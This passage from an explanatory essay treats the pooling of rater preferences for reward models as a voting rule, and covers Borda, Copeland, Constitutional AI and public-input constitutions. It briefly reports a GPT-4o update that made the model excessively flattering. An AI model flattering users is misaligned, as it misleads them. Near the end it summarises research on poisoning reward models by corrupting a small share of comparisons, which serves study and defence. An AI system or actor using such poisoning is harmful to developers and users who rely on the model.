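The simplest practice is to have one rater judge each comparison and then pool the picks. Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models describes more than a million comparisons collected this way. Raters also marked how much better the chosen response was, on a four-level scale, and Meta added this to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

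where m is larger for stronger preferences. The reward model then had to put a wider gap between responses when the rater felt strongly, which restored some of the information that plain picks leave out. Meta dropped m for Llama 3 in 2024, reporting that it helped less as the data grew.

Developers who collect several judgments per pair commonly reduce them to a majority label, which changes the implicit voting rule from Borda to Copeland. Others average numerical ratings, which reflects average utility only if raters use the scale in the same way.

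Developers can also discard pairs on which raters strongly disagree, as the original public release of HelpSteer2 did. This makes the labels more consistent, but a reward model trained on the remaining data still has to score responses to contentious questions, which it does by extrapolating from uncontentious ones.

Explicit voting rules are rare, but the volunteer project OpenAssistant used a version of Tideman's ranked pairs method to merge contributors' rankings for its 2023 dataset. This method accepts majority preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In the five-rater example, it would accept Medium over Long first, then Short over both, so Short would win.

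Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested two of these choices by training Bradley-Terry reward models from Meta's Llama 3 8B, one on majority labels and one on every rater's label. On new MultiPref pairs, the majority-label model gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed, and 66% when most raters called the pair a tie. Training on every label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%. But with either kind of label, the reward gaps on divisive pairs were about as wide as on pairs where raters agreed.

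A reward model that fit every label perfectly would give both responses the same score when raters were evenly split. These pairs were new, so the reward model had to predict from the text alone which ones would divide raters, and it apparently couldn't. Training a reward model to output a distribution of scores made it noticeably better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on.

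Users' votes can also feed into training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update combined several changes, so it isn't a clean test of an aggregation rule, but it does show that how a developer weights one pool of judgments against another can visibly change a product.

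Developers may not have thought of aggregating rater preferences as voting. In Interconnects' *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, a prominent RLHF researcher admitted in 2024 to having had "no idea" that whole subfields of economics studied these problems. The choices the post lists include whether several people should label the same response and whether the reward model should have information about who they are.

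### When an AI applies the principles

Developers now train reward models on comparisons made by AI systems as well as by humans. Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI describes an early example that used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness. For each harmlessness comparison, the developers drew one of 16 written principles at random and asked a language model which response fitted it better.

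Fitting a reward model to the pooled results averages over the principles, much as ordinary RLHF averages over raters. A principle's influence depends on how many others make a similar point. If three of the 16 principles warn against toxicity in different words, that concern is counted three times. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution is itself the product of aggregation.

Later developers have combined AI judgments in other ways. For its R1 model, released in 2025, DeepSeek had an earlier model judge each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek then averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a clear difference. Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model compare its own responses using rubrics (written criteria for a good answer). Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible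 responses.

| Practice | Example | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Pool individual picks | InstructGPT, Llama 2 | Roughly Borda, if comparisons are evenly spread |
| Fit to majority labels | Common when several raters judge a pair | Copeland |
| Average the ratings | HelpSteer2 | Average utility, if raters share a scale |
| Merge rankings by ranked pairs | OpenAssistant | A rule that always picks a Condorcet winner |
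| Draw a principle for each comparison | Constitutional AI | Roughly Borda, with principles as voters |
| Average repeated AI judgments | DeepSeek-R1 | One judge's average opinion |

It is unclear how much pooled human comparisons matter in 2026. Developers still list human feedback among their methods, but the leading ones publish too little about their training to show what share of the reward comes from it. Human judgments probably matter most where a program can't check the answer, which is also where raters disagree most.

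Replacing human raters with AI judges reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. *TaP* (2025) found that AI judges agreed with one another on more than 90% of a sample of 300 pairs, well above the rate for human raters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI judges disagreed on safety labels for 10% to 20% of examples, even within the same model family.

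High agreement among AI judges may only reflect a shared bias. All three judges that Jha tested agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with its experts. They also reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places.

Using a single AI judge can also raise an aggregation problem. Researchers have found cycles in the preferences of individual language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that such a model contains several consistent orderings and that each answer reflects a weighted mixture of them. If this is right, replacing many raters with one model moves some of the aggregation inside the model, where it follows a rule that nobody chose.

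### Public input with a stated rule

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and it found two. The organisers then scored each statement by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies together the proportions of each group that agree with it. If the groups are equally large, a statement with 95% support in one and 25% in the other has the same average support as a statement with 60% in both, but it scores 0.24 instead of 0.36. The rule therefore favours statements that neither group rejects. It resembles the egalitarian product of utilities mentioned earlier,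 but applies to groups instead of individuals.

Anthropic removed duplicates, rewrote the chosen statements as principles and trained a model on them. This model and one trained on Anthropic's own constitution performed about equally in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Both were research models about the size of Claude Instant, a small product of the time. The exercise had one documented effect on a major release. When Anthropic trained Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle about disability from the public constitution.

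OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

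Researchers and an AI system turned these gaps into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers, rather than a voting rule, decided which ones to adopt. They accepted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant. It reported changes to the document but did not report any measured change in its models.

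Hitzig and colleagues later used the same study to build scoring rubrics, and this time they did state their rules. To get the crowd's order of responses, they averaged each response's position across all participants' rankings, which is exactly a Borda count. They scored the rubrics differently. Participants rated criteria such as "present both sides" from −10 to 10, and each criterion's weight was

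average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average therefore gets a weight of 10, the same as a criterion that only its author rates, at 10. The small exponent lets one person's idea influence the result, but it also means that 16 people have only twice the weight of one. Because the rule averages ratings, participants who exaggerate gain influence, just as they do when a developer uses the mean instead of the median.

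In a follow-up with 982 people and new responses, the rubric scores predicted individual choices just over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's Borda ranking on about 75% of pairs. OpenAI presents the rubrics as a diagnostic tool, and the scores it reports for its GPT-5 models measure agreement with this crowd. The study provides no evidence that the rubrics have shaped a deployed model.

### Strategic voting outside the theorems

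The best evidence that people exploit Borda-type rules comes from elections. Benjamin Reilly's 2002 article *Social Choice in the South Seas* describes two Pacific island states that used them. In Kiribati, members of parliament ranked four candidates to decide who could stand in the popular vote for president. Reilly reports that tactical voting had been an important part of this process since at least 1991. The setting suited tactical voting because the voters were a few dozen politicians who knew one another's preferences and cared a great deal about the result.

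Nauru has elected its parliament since 1971 with a rule that gives one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. A rival moved from second place to third loses only a sixth of the value of a first place, compared with half under a three-way Borda count. In the five-rater example, Nauru's rule gives Short 3.67 points, Medium 3.5 and Long 2, so the majority's choice wins. However, a developer couldn't apply the rule to pooled comparisons.

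Public leaderboards that use Bradley-Terry scores, such as Chatbot Arena, are closer to reward models. In 2025, one research team estimated that hundreds of dishonest votes could improve a model's rank on Chatbot Arena, and another estimated that it would take roughly a thousand. The leaderboard had well over a million votes at the time. Both results came from simulations, and neither shows that anyone has rigged the live rankings.

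*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study led by researchers at Cohere, found selective entry on Chatbot Arena, where Meta had privately tested 27 model variants before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, because scores depend partly on luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, their scores differed by 17 points. The leaderboard's operators disputed several of the study's conclusions.

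That April, Meta had also advertised that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the leaderboard. The public version later entered at about 32nd. In these cases the companies chose which candidates to enter, and the voters may all have been honest. The theorems on strategic voting don't cover this. A developer who selects the responses that raters compare has similar influence.

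There seems to be no documented case of paid raters misreporting their preferences to steer a model, but experiments show that it could work. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found that corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to compromise a reward model, although the effect carried over to the trained policy only at around 5%. Five percent is a large share for a single rater, but a coordinated group could reach it.

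Most of the misconduct that researchers have documented among online workers is meant to save effort. One 2023 study estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it. The lack of known attempts by raters to steer a model is only weak evidence that none have occurred, since developers can rarely check one rater's choice against another's.
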